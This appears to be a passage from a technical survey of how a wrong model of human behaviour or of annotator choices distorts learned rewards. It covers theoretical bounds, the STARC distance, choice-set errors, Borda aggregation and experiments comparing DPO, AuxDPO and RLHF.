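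For unlimited data, a shorter argument is valid. Let L be the expected loss under the assumed model, with its minimum at θ°. The curvature of L gives (c/2)‖θ° − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ°). L(θ*) equals the entropy of the person's actions plus K, and no prediction can have an expected loss below that entropy. Therefore

‖θ° − θ*‖² ≤ 2K/c.

This argument needs no assumption about the curvature of the true behaviour, so it applies to Ana even though Theorem 3 does not. She is careless, which is a common fault, and picks even a very bad answer at least 10% of the time. The logarithm of a probability with such a floor isn't concave, which violates the assumption in Theorem 3. With Θ = [−2, 2] and all three pairs equally common, K = 0.0114 and L has a second derivative of at least 0.094, so the bound on the error is 0.49. The true error is 0.26.

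The bound in Theorem 3 leaves out sampling error, so it does not depend on the number of comparisons, n. Hong and colleagues assume that θ* is the unique minimizer of ℓ* on the dataset itself. They do this to set aside the separate problem of different rewards that produce the same behaviour, but the assumption also removes ordinary sampling error. The theorem therefore implies that a learner with the correct model (K = 0) makes no error, even after a single comparison. But when Ana happened to pick two steps 78 times out of 100, the correct model gave an estimate of 1.27 instead of 1. In the example with normal distributions, the bound is b², while the expected squared error is b² + 1/n. For b = 0.1 and n = 100, the bound is half the expected squared error.

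Adding the estimation error around θ° repairs this. If the observations are independent, Θ is convex and the sample loss also has curvature c,

√(E‖θ̂ − θ*‖²) ≤ √(2K/c) + √(tr(G)/(c²n)),

where G is again the covariance of one gradient term at θ°. For careless Ana, the second term is about 0.06 after 10,000 evenly spread comparisons. The first term stays at 0.49 however many she makes.

Hong and colleagues explain that log-concavity requires that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it does not become more attractive again. They give a counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up is the best move for θ between 0 and 4 and between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

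Taken literally, the condition also excludes every Bradley-Terry learner with linear rewards and more than one parameter, because the loss on a single comparison is flat in any direction of θ in which the two answers do not differ. The shorter argument avoids this problem because it requires curvature only on average over pairs. For linear rewards, c is then at least γα, where γ is the smallest slope of σ and α is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the expected value of uuᵀ.

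### Wrong beliefs and short-sightedness

Two corollaries bound K for specific human errors in tasks with many successive decisions. The discount factor ω is the weight a person gives to the next step's value relative to the present one's (it is usually written γ, but here γ is the slope of σ). R_max is the largest reward, and |A| is the number of actions.

People may be wrong about the consequences of their actions. Psychologists have found, for example, that people underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over chance. If Δ_P is the largest total difference between the transition probabilities the person believes in and those the learner assumes, then

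K ≤ 2|A|·R_max·Δ_P/(1 − ω)².

People may also be short-sighted. If the person's discount factor is ω* and the learner assumes ω̃, then

K ≤ 2|A|·R_max·|ω̃ − ω*|/((1 − ω̃)(1 − ω*)).

Both bounds go to zero as the error does, but their constants are very large. A grid task from the same paper has five actions, a goal worth 3, ω = 0.98, and θ between 1 and 4. For Δ_P = 0.1, the first bound is 7,500. The squared error in θ can't exceed 9 anyway, so for c = 1 the result is informative only if Δ_P is below 0.00006.

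A sharper bound is possible when errors are small. The divergence between two noisily optimal policies is at most half the square of the largest difference between their action values, which gives K ≤ ½(R_max·Δ_P/(1 − ω)²)². The error in θ then shrinks in proportion to Δ_P rather than to its square root. This fits the experiments of Hong and colleagues, in which reward error fell steadily as the behaviour model improved.

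*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves a comparable result for comparisons between sequences of actions. The learner computes each sequence's features from an imperfect model of the world, which shifts them in proportion to the length of the sequence and the error in the learner's beliefs. A strong-convexity argument then accounts for this shift in the bound on the reward parameters.

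### Rewards that rank policies alike

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They regard a behaviour model f as a function that turns a reward R into a policy. The person really behaves according to another function, g. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward whose policy under f matches the policy it observes. Given a distance d between rewards, f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if

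1. f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε,
2. f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε,
3. f can produce every policy that g produces, and
4. f and g differ.

The first condition matters most because it keeps the learned reward within ε of the truth. The third ensures that the learner never observes behaviour that its model rules out. Careless Ana's choices violate it, because no rewards for the three answers give exactly her choice probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model. The third condition is easy to meet in sequential tasks because, under the usual noisy model, every policy that gives each action a positive probability can be explained by some reward. The learner therefore can't tell from the fit that its model is wrong.

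If rewards with the same policy under f are always at distance zero, f is ε-robust to g exactly when the person behaves as f predicts for some other reward within ε of the true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes such behavior in every environment, with the model's predictions all based on the same θ, close to the true one. The total error then splits into an estimation error and a fixed shift.

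**The STARC distance.** Euclidean distance between rewards can be misleading. Doubling a reward changes it a great deal without changing which policy is better, while replacing a tiny reward by its negative changes it very little but reverses every ranking. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if one can turn one into the other by three kinds of change:

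- multiplying the reward by a positive constant,
- potential shaping, which adds ωΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, for any function Φ, and
- redistributing reward among the possible results of an action without changing its expected reward.

The STARC distance is unaffected by all three. It standardizes each reward by finding the reward with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution, then scaling that reward to length 1. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two standardized rewards. It is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for opposite rankings, and about 0.71 (half of √2) for unrelated rewards, whose standardized versions are at right angles. If only one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally, its standardized version is zero and the distance is 0.5. The distance also bounds regret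 from above and below. Up to a constant, it equals the largest share of the available true reward that someone could lose by moving to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high.

For a single choice among Ana's three answers, standardizing means subtracting the mean and rescaling. If the true rewards are 0, 3 and 3 and the learner returns 1.18 per step, the STARC distance is 0.26.

### Small errors in discounting and in the model of the world

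A common mistake is to assume the wrong temperature, meaning how noisily the person acts. If this is the learner's only mistake, it learns the true reward multiplied by a constant, so the STARC distance is zero. The results for other mistakes are negative.

**Small changes in behaviour.** Skalse and Abate show that a behaviour model tolerates every small change in the observed policy if and only if rewards that are far apart always lead to clearly different policies. No continuous model meets this condition over all rewards. People with the rewards 0.001R and −0.001R both act almost at random, but the STARC distance between these rewards is 1. Requiring every reward to have the same Euclidean norm doesn't help, because one can add the same large potential-shaping term to both.

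A lower limit on the size of the standardized reward would rule out this construction. Ana, for example, could not be almost indifferent. If θ* ≥ 0.5, she prefers one extra step at least 62% of the time, and a modelling error must shift that figure by more than 12 percentage points before the learner gets the sign of θ* wrong.

**The discount factor.** If f is invariant to potential shaping, as all standard models are, then any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a STARC distance of at least 0.5. Suppose a person can finish a task at once for a reward of 0, or first take an extra step with a reward of −97 and then finish for a reward of 100. Her discount factor is 0.99, so the longer route is worth −97 + 0.99 × 100 = 2, and she usually takes it. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 can infer only that the reward for the step plus 0.95 times the reward for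 finishing equals 2. Rewards of 97 for the step and −100 for finishing satisfy this, but with her discount factor they make the longer route worth −2.

A developer who optimizes these wrong rewards in the same task, with the same wrong discount factor, still gets the longer route because the two mistakes cancel. This holds generally for the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the most frequent action is always the best one. The suboptimality gap can therefore be zero even when the STARC distance is large. But someone who only wants to reproduce the person's policy can copy it without learning a reward. A learned reward is useful mainly in new situations, where the mistakes may not cancel.

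The same theorem holds when the learner has the wrong transition probabilities, because the standard models of human behavior also predict no change when reward is redistributed among an action's possible outcomes and its average stays the same. In Skalse and Abate's example, a person walks on a grid with a slippery floor, where a step right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The learner assumes the floor is dry. A person who gets 1 for each of these moves behaves like one who gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, since both average 1. On a dry floor, the first person would want to go right and the second would want to avoid doing so.

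An error in the learner's probabilities, however small, can have a large effect if the rewards are large enough compared with the differences in expected reward that guide the person's choices. Suppose an action has two possible results, and the learner is wrong about their probabilities by 0.001. This error changes the action's expected reward by 1 if the rewards of the two results differ by 1,000. Skalse and Abate allow such rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, which limits the change to 2R_max × 0.001. This limit alone would not change the STARC result, because the STARC distance ignores scale and one can shrink every reward to fit.

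### Assumptions about the true reward

In an appendix to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider whether the rewards in these examples are too strange to occur. Assumptions about the true reward alone do not remove the results on discounting and transitions, because every true reward has a counterpart that the learner cannot distinguish from it and that ranks policies very differently. The result on small changes in behaviour is more open to the objection, since it relies on true rewards close to zero. They argue that how the learner chooses among equally good fits makes little difference, because for most of the models they study the set of equally good fits is either harmless or very wide.

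Restricting both the true and the learned reward can help. If rewards may depend only on the situation and the action, not on the result, no two differ by redistribution, so the negative theorem about transitions no longer applies. If each reward function rewards only a single transition, potential shaping cannot turn one into another, so the theorem about discounting no longer applies. Neither restriction guarantees robustness, however. The Boltzmann-rational model still preserves the ranking of policies exactly only if, for every permitted reward, the person acts as the model predicts at some temperature.

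The restriction works only if the true reward satisfies it, so it again assumes realizability. A wide set of rewards contains pairs that the learner confuses, but narrowing the set may exclude the true reward and turn case 3 into case 1 or 2. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness doesn't apply when the true reward lies outside the set.

For comparisons, a bound on reward differences is still possible when both assumptions fail. Ana's actual choice probabilities correspond to certain reward differences under the Bradley-Terry model. Let D be the root-mean-square distance between these and the true differences, and let A again be the approximation error on the compared pairs. The learner behaves as if the implied differences were the true ones, so the earlier bound applies to them, and the closest reward in Θ is at most A + D away. With unlimited data, the triangle inequality gives

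e(θ̂) ≤ (A + D)/(2√g) + D,

where g now also covers the implied differences. This includes all three cases. For careless Ana, A = 0 and D = 0.38. With Θ = [−2, 2] the bound is 1.8, compared with a true error of 0.37, so it is loose, but it goes to zero if both A and D do.

Learning the behaviour model from the same data as the reward is difficult because many combinations of the two explain the same actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations does not single out the right combination. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore uses behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known to learn a direct mapping from behaviour to reward.

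### Why the verdicts differ

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will lead to better rewards. Skalse and Abate conclude that even a nearly perfect model guarantees little. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measure error, as Ana's examples show:

| Example | Distance in θ | STARC distance | Suboptimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ* = 2, learner returns 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
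| θ* = 1, careless choices, learner returns 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| θ* = 0.01, learner returns −0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| True rewards 0, 3, 3, learner returns 1.18 | undefined | 0.26 | 0 |
| True rewards 0, 1, 0, learner returns 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Parameter distance penalizes mistakes of scale that leave the best answer unchanged. STARC gives its worst score to the third example, where Ana hardly cares which answer she gets, because it measures regret relative to the true reward at stake, and her loss of 0.02 is the largest possible. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds a similar mismatch between squared error and pairwise ordering accuracy. A reward model can order every pair of answers correctly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error, and a small squared error doesn't guarantee correct ordering.

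The assumptions differ even more, because strong log-concavity excludes exactly the pairs of rewards on which Skalse and Abate's results on discounting and transitions depend. If two parameter vectors led to the same policy, strong log-concavity would make every action more probable at the midpoint between them than at either end, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1. Skalse and Abate criticize the condition as opaque and note that the best-fitting reward is not unique in most real problems. Their criticism is fair for general sequential tasks, but it is weaker for comparisons with linear rewards and well-spread data, where only the constant in the reward is arbitrary and the analyst can remove it.

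The two analyses also use different worst cases. Hong and colleagues' Theorem 3 averages over the data and requires a good model only at θ*. Under Skalse and Abate's criterion, a model fails if there is even one pair of confusable rewards, however unlikely either reward may be.

### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper prefers flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

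The error can reverse the learned reward even with unlimited data. Suppose Ana has θ* = 1 and sees only a one-step and a two-step answer, while the learner's model assumes she could also have picked three steps. She picks two steps 73% of the time. Because she never picks three steps, the learner infers that she dislikes long answers and estimates θ ≈ −0.41. A policy that follows this estimate gives one-step answers and loses 2 units of reward. This doesn't contradict the bound 2K/c, because the modelling error K is 1.09 here, about a hundred times its value for carelessness.

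Freedman and colleagues classify errors about which options a person could choose from by whether the person had access to the best option and by how the real and assumed sets of options overlap. They simulated 24 cases of each type on small grids and measured regret relative to a learner that knows the real set. Median regret was zero for every type. Mean regret was highest, at 2.06 with a maximum of 24.7, when the person lacked the best option and each set contained options missing from the other. In that case, the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set, which leads the learner to conclude the opposite of the truth. Mean regret was 0.23 when the person lacked the best option but the assumed set contained everything the person could choose.

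Freedman and colleagues also prove that expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from the actual set as from the assumed one, and if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles reversed. The learner's loss in one arrangement then equals its gain in the other. Real oversights rarely balance like this, since people tend to miss the same kinds of options. In a test with a simulated person who considered only routes ending at the goal, regret was 0.67. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set. This seems sensible if the person knows the best option, but the peanut robot went wrong by assuming too large a set.

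### Annotators who disagree

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward to them. Even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the pooled choices generally don't. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, which is information that affects the feedback but is missing from the training data, such as who gave it. They prove that standard preference learning then combines people's preferences using a voting rule called the Borda count.

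The reason is short if the learner can give each answer any reward and all pairs are equally common. Let q_ij be the share of choices that favour answer i over answer j, with q_ii = ½. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives, for every i,

Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j q_ij.

The left-hand side increases with r_i, so the learned rewards rank the answers by the right-hand side. The right-hand side is the answer's Borda count, the sum of its win rates against all the answers.

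If the true reward is the average over people, the Borda count can rank the wrong answer first. Suppose 60% of annotators value answer A at 3 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. The average reward is 1.8 for A and 4 for B. But A wins 57% of comparisons, so the learner chooses A, and the average reward is 2.2 lower than it would be with B. This happens because σ is nearly flat for large differences, so a difference of 10 produces almost the same choices as a difference of 5.

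Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this problem using distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward a method delivers. It can be large even with only two answers, A and B. If 96% of people prefer A by 0.1 and 4% prefer B by 10, A wins slightly more than half of the comparisons, although B's average reward is about four times as high. When rewards lie between 0 and a large number M, the ratio can reach about M/2 in examples like this, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it.

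These averages also depend on the assumption that rewards are comparable between people. The Bradley-Terry model sets the scale of each person's reward by how consistently that person chooses, so it treats an annotator who has strong preferences but answers carelessly as having weak ones.

The learned ranking can also depend on which answers people compare. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, all without mistakes. If they compare only A and B, A ranks first. If they compare all three pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C. B's total is higher, so adding C, which everyone ranks below B, moves B ahead of A. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution indicates that people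 may disagree about an answer, which a single averaged score would not show.

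## Experiments with simulated choosers, people and language models

An experimenter who writes the true reward function can measure directly how wrong the learned one is. This is possible in simulations and in games with a set goal. It is harder with language models, because nobody can write down the reward that people have in mind.

### Simulated people with known biases

Hong and colleagues tested wrong behaviour models in three small grid worlds. A simulated person can earn a reward of 1 by stopping at a waypoint, or a larger reward, θ, by reaching a goal. Some squares contain lava that traps the person, and the person slips in an unintended direction on 30% of moves. The learner knows everything except θ and assumes that the person is noisily optimal, but the person either underestimates the chance of slipping or is short-sighted.

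These biases can make the estimate of θ too high or too low. Suppose the goal is worth θ = 3, and a person can take the waypoint or try for the goal, which she would reach 70% of the time. If she thinks her chance is 90%, she values the attempt at 2.7, and a learner that assumes 70% infers θ = 2.7/0.7 ≈ 3.9. If instead the goal is certain but ten steps away, and she is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.95 rather than the assumed 0.98, the learner infers θ ≈ 2.2.

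In all three grids, a small divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour produced a small error in θ, and the error grew with the divergence. In one grid, both the error and the divergence rose especially fast as the person became more overconfident, so the divergence predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. Hong and colleagues calculated exactly how often the person visits each square, so none of the error comes from sampling. They find the results consistent with their bound of 2K/c on the squared error, but this is a weak test because any squared error below 2K/c would satisfy the bound.

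They repeated the experiment in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Here θ is the horizontal position of the pad, between 0 and 1, and the learner assumes near-optimal play. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft. To simulate others who were still learning the game, the experimenters stopped their training early. Again, smaller divergences went with smaller errors. The impossibility theorem of Hong and colleagues applies to the game because its actions are continuous, but the proof requires a bias whose effect is concentrated on exactly the actions in the dataset, and neither of these biases meets that requirement.

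In all these experiments, θ is a single number inside the range the learner considers, so they test case 3 but not cases 1 or 2. They also don't test Skalse and Abate's negative results on discounting and transitions. Those results require two reward functions that differ by potential shaping or redistribution, and the hypothesis space contains no such pair when the learner can change only the goal's reward or the pad's position.

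### A reward network that is probably too small

Chen and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forwards. They labelled 10,000 pairs according to the simulator's own reward function and trained a network with 84 parameters on 100 of them. Then they added 50 comparisons, either at random or with their own method, which looks for comparisons that raise the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. They scored each network on the whole set of pairs:

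| Training data | Accuracy | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons | 73.39% | 0.567 | 0.662 |
| 50 more at random | 77.43% | 0.679 | 0.735 |
| 50 more by their method | 96.43% | 0.991 | 0.993 |

The difference between the last two rows is large, but the table gives only one figure per network, with no spread over repeated runs. The method also adds a constraint on the eigenvalue when it refits the network, so better data may not explain the whole gain. The labels may also be less noisy than the theory assumes. With Bradley-Terry noise, even a perfect reward function could reach 96% accuracy only if the average reward difference within a pair were at least 3.3.

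A policy won't necessarily learn well from a highly accurate reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can be extremely slow if the reward model gives similar rewards to the answers the policy produces, even if it ranks them all correctly. Chen and colleagues also trained policies on their learned rewards, and the policy based on the third network came closer to one trained on the true reward than the policy based on random comparisons did.

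The network probably cannot represent the true reward, which is the robot's forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squares of its six motor commands. The simulator describes each state with 17 numbers, so the current state, the next state and the commands give the network 40 inputs. With one hidden layer, 84 parameters are exactly enough for two hidden units (80 input weights, two biases and two output weights).

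Such a network depends on its inputs only through two weighted sums. With the states held fixed, the six commands can change in at least four independent directions without affecting the output, although the true cost changes. The next state also depends on the commands, but it is very unlikely to supply the missing squared terms, so the true reward almost certainly lies outside the hypothesis space. The experiment is therefore an example of case 2, even though the theorems it accompanies assume realizability.

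But the approximation error seems to be small. If the commands are uniformly random, the cost has a standard deviation of only 0.07. If the speed has a standard deviation of 1, a network that predicted the speed exactly and left out the cost would still have a correlation of 0.997 with the true reward.

The result is therefore encouraging but does little to answer the open question. With well-chosen data, a misspecified network can come close to the true reward when some member of its class is close, as expected from the earlier bound on average reward error. But there is no parameter error to measure. Accuracy and correlation also ignore errors of scale, so both would be perfect in the case 1 example, where θ* = 2 and the learner returns 1.

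Training sets of 100 and 150 comparisons are also too small to show whether the error levels off. In Ana's example with θ* = 1 and the family θk, the root-mean-square error in a reward difference falls from about 0.27 after 100 comparisons to 0.027 after 10,000. If her true rewards are 0, 3 and 3, it falls only from 1.34 to 1.31 over the same range. To tell these two patterns apart on HalfCheetah, one would need thousands of comparisons and would have to repeat the experiment with more hidden units.

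### The three-answer example in simulation

Gopalan and colleagues ran experiments on their own counterexample, in which the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0 and the starting policy earns 1 on average. Besides DPO and AuxDPO, they tested IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP, which adds a penalty that encourages a high probability for preferred answers.

With 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3 and five of every other pair, the average reward fell to 0.895 with DPO and to 0.969 with both IPO and DPOP, but rose to 1.199 with AuxDPO. With ten comparisons of each pair, it rose to 1.17 with DPO, 1.03 with IPO and 1.20 with AuxDPO. IPO changed the average reward less than DPO on both datasets because it moved θ by only 0.10 each time, compared with about 0.4 for DPO.

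In the first run, DPO returned θ = 0.40, the same value it would return with unlimited data in these proportions. An estimate from 60 random choices would have a standard error of about 0.22, so the experimenters seem to have used expected choice frequencies rather than randomly sampled ones. If so, the simulation confirms the calculation but doesn't show how often DPO would fail on a real sample of this size.

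### Ten people playing Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a simpler version of Lunar Lander with discrete actions. They pooled the games and used behaviour cloning to train a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, so they crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was away from the centre.

The cloned policy then served as the "true" human policy. The learner's behaviour model followed this policy with probability α and otherwise played near-optimally. As α rose, both the divergence and the error in θ fell, with no sign that a small modelling error could cause a large error in θ.

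If a model follows the true policy with probability α, its divergence is mathematically guaranteed to be at most ln(1/α), which is 0.69 for α = 0.5, and never to rise as α increases. Only the fall in reward error is an empirical finding, and it applies to one way of correcting a wrong model, which is to mix in the true policy. Developers who want to improve a model of people don't have the true policy. Their model could become better on average but worse for the few actions that reveal most about the reward.

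Pooling also turns ten players into one average player, so the experiment leaves out disagreement between people. Any habit the cloning missed is also absent from the "true" behaviour. The experimenters know the true reward only because the game sets the goal, and that reward again lies within the learner's hypothesis space. Still, the bias comes from real people instead of a formula, so this is the most realistic of the tests with a known reward.

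### DPO and AuxDPO in language models

Gopalan and colleagues compared the methods on three language models, using two benchmarks. RewardBench V2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected answers. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, which they turned into comparisons by pairing the correct answer with a wrong one. For in-domain tests, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. For out-of-domain tests, they trained on UltraFeedback, a large collection of comparisons based on AI feedback.

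A model is correct on a pair if it rates the preferred answer as more likely than the rejected one. The table gives the change in accuracy as a percentage of the base model's accuracy:

| Model and benchmark | DPO, in domain | AuxDPO, in domain | DPO, out of domain | AuxDPO, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.14 | 63.26 | 8.16 | 14.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench V2 | 56.01 | 66.72 | 14.31 | 32.44 |
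| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.58 | 45.83 | 6.25 | 12.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench V2 | 77.21 | 86.37 | 14.11 | 43.27 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.12 | 61.78 | 11.34 | 22.22 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench V2 | 55.10 | 65.31 | −8.16 | 18.36 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, but IPO did better than AuxDPO out of domain with Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro, gaining 14.58%. DPO, IPO and DPOP all made Qwen3 worse than its base model out of domain on RewardBench V2.

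Relative changes can make the differences look larger than they are. The four figures for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro match what a base accuracy of 49% would give if all accuracies were rounded to whole percentages. Out of domain, DPO would then have reached 53% and AuxDPO 56%.

The gap between DPO and AuxDPO was much wider in a second test, in which Llama 3.1 8B generated its answers to MMLU-Pro. The base model got 25.37% right. Out of domain, DPO raised this to 27.06% and AuxDPO to 39.26%. In domain, they reached 46.60% and 51.95%. Although DPO raised the out-of-domain average, it lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects listed. Accuracy fell from 38.06% to 32.55% in history, from 27.25% to 23.61% in law and from 55.93% to 52.44% in biology, with smaller losses in economics and health. AuxDPO improved on the base model in all ten.

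These losses resemble the counterexample, in which DPO leaves the policy worse than it started. But they may have a different cause, because benchmark accuracy isn't the reward behind the training data. A model trained on UltraFeedback could improve by UltraFeedback's standards while getting more history questions wrong. The tests cannot measure parameter error or reward error because nobody observes the true reward. The tests also cannot separate the effects of misspecification from those of a shift in the kind of question, too little data or imperfect optimization.

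Training on MMLU-Pro itself doesn't solve this problem, because the correct answer is always labeled as preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry model, any finite reward function gives the worse answer some chance of being preferred, so none generates these labels.

Gopalan and colleagues came closer to isolating misspecification by varying how much of each model they trained. They trained the last 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's blocks, or all of them, with 20 random seeds per setting. For some in-domain tests, they trained only the last block or a few small matrices added to it. Accuracy generally rose with the share of trainable parameters, but there was little gain beyond 75%. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the two most restricted settings.

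This fits the theory, because fewer trainable parameters mean a narrower policy class and hence more misspecification. But fewer parameters also mean fewer equations constraining AuxDPO's extra variables, which gives those variables more freedom. Because both change at once, AuxDPO's larger advantage doesn't show how much of DPO's deficit comes from misspecification.

### A reward model in place of the true reward

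Shi and colleagues used a fixed reward model as the true reward so that the true reward would be known. This model scores harmlessness and is based on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They trained another copy of GPT-2 Large with RLHF or online DPO on 10,000 prompts and ran each experiment with three seeds.

The researchers limited the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and limited the reward model by freezing everything except the last block and the output layer. The "strong" reward model was the true reward. In the learning curves, RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited and worse when only the reward model was limited, as the theory predicts. RLHF also did worse when both were limited, a case in which the theory allows either result.

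The comparison with a limited, frozen policy is cleaner because both methods use the true reward. RLHF fits the policy's implicit reward differences to the true ones by least squares, while online DPO fits the choice probabilities. This difference mattered even with a fully trainable policy. When Shi and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF gained a clear advantage at the larger scales. A likely reason is that the logistic function σ flattens out as reward differences grow. If the rewards of two answers differ by 1 before scaling, the slope of σ at the scaled difference falls from 0.24 at a scale of 0.4 to 0.018 at a scale of 4. Some of RLHF's advantage with the frozen policy may therefore come from the loss function instead of the policy's limits.

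The experiment with a limited reward model changes several things at once. The strong model has no estimation error because it needed no training. The weak one has fewer trainable parameters and learned from about 9,000 comparisons. Its labels also appear to come from the original dataset, not from the reward model that defines the true reward. Online DPO received exact choice probabilities calculated from the true reward. RLHF could therefore have lost even with a reward model of unlimited capacity, because it had worse information.

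Shi and colleagues also compared how well RLHF and DPO learn rewards from 1,000 to 9,000 of the dataset's comparisons. When data were scarce, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward. This result supports their theorem on sample efficiency, but it concerns estimation error rather than misspecification. They also cite larger studies with similar patterns, including one in which DPO beat RLHF when RLHF used a weak reward model. That model was trained for only three epochs, so it may have been weak as much from too little training as from too few parameters.

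### Changing only the size of the reward model

Measuring the effect of approximation error requires keeping the true reward and the comparisons fixed while changing only the reward model's capacity. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) partly follows this design. In one set of experiments, GPT-4.1 Nano labels all the comparisons, and the learned reward models have 0.5, 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. But the largest model learns from 43,008 comparisons and the two smaller ones from 86,016. Each reward model also starts from the policy of the same size, which produces the answers that the labeller compares. Changing the reward model's size therefore also changes the policy and the data.

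Such an experiment could also help decide between conflicting predictions. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), misspecification of size m causes a loss of order m for DPO but only of order m² for RLHF, provided the reward model's width is at least of order n/m, where n is the number of comparisons. This condition is demanding because the required width grows in proportion to n. For m = 0.08, the losses are about 0.08 for DPO and 0.006 for RLHF. With a narrower reward model, both methods should degrade by comparable amounts. Shi and colleagues instead predict that DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the reward model is too small, as long as the policy class contains the best policy. The two analyses define misspecification differently, so both could be right in their own settings.

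### Why the experiments look milder than the theorems

One bad example is enough to prove a worst-case theorem, and the person proving it can choose the reward, the data and the human error to produce that example. Hong and colleagues instead tested a handful of ordinary biases in two kinds of game. Their experiments are good evidence that such biases can cause modest errors, but they cover too few biases and games to show how rare the bad cases are.

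The experiments with known rewards also use hypothesis spaces that are too simple for some failures. Misspecification amplification requires a reward function that is accurate on common cases and badly wrong on rare ones. Unlike a large language model, a network with two hidden units cannot single out one rare combination of 40 inputs, because every other input with the same two weighted sums gets the same reward. The evaluation by Chen and colleagues would probably miss a rare error even if the network could make one, because it covers only 10,000 pairs. Policy training is a better test because it searches for high rewards, but their policies could exploit only the errors that this small network can make.

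The results for language models are less reassuring. DPO sometimes performed worse than the base model in the out-of-domain tests, where the theory of distribution shift also predicts the most trouble. Unfortunately, the true reward is unknown in these experiments.

The set-up of Shi and colleagues could fill the gap with few changes. Their true reward is a GPT-2 Large model, so a fully trainable reward model of the same architecture can represent it exactly. An experimenter could label one large set of comparisons with this true reward, then train reward models with one, nine, 18 or all 36 blocks unfrozen on increasingly large samples of the set. If training works well, the error of the full model should keep falling, while the errors of restricted models that cannot represent the true reward should level off. Training a policy against each reward model would then show how much the remaining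 error lowers the policy's true reward.
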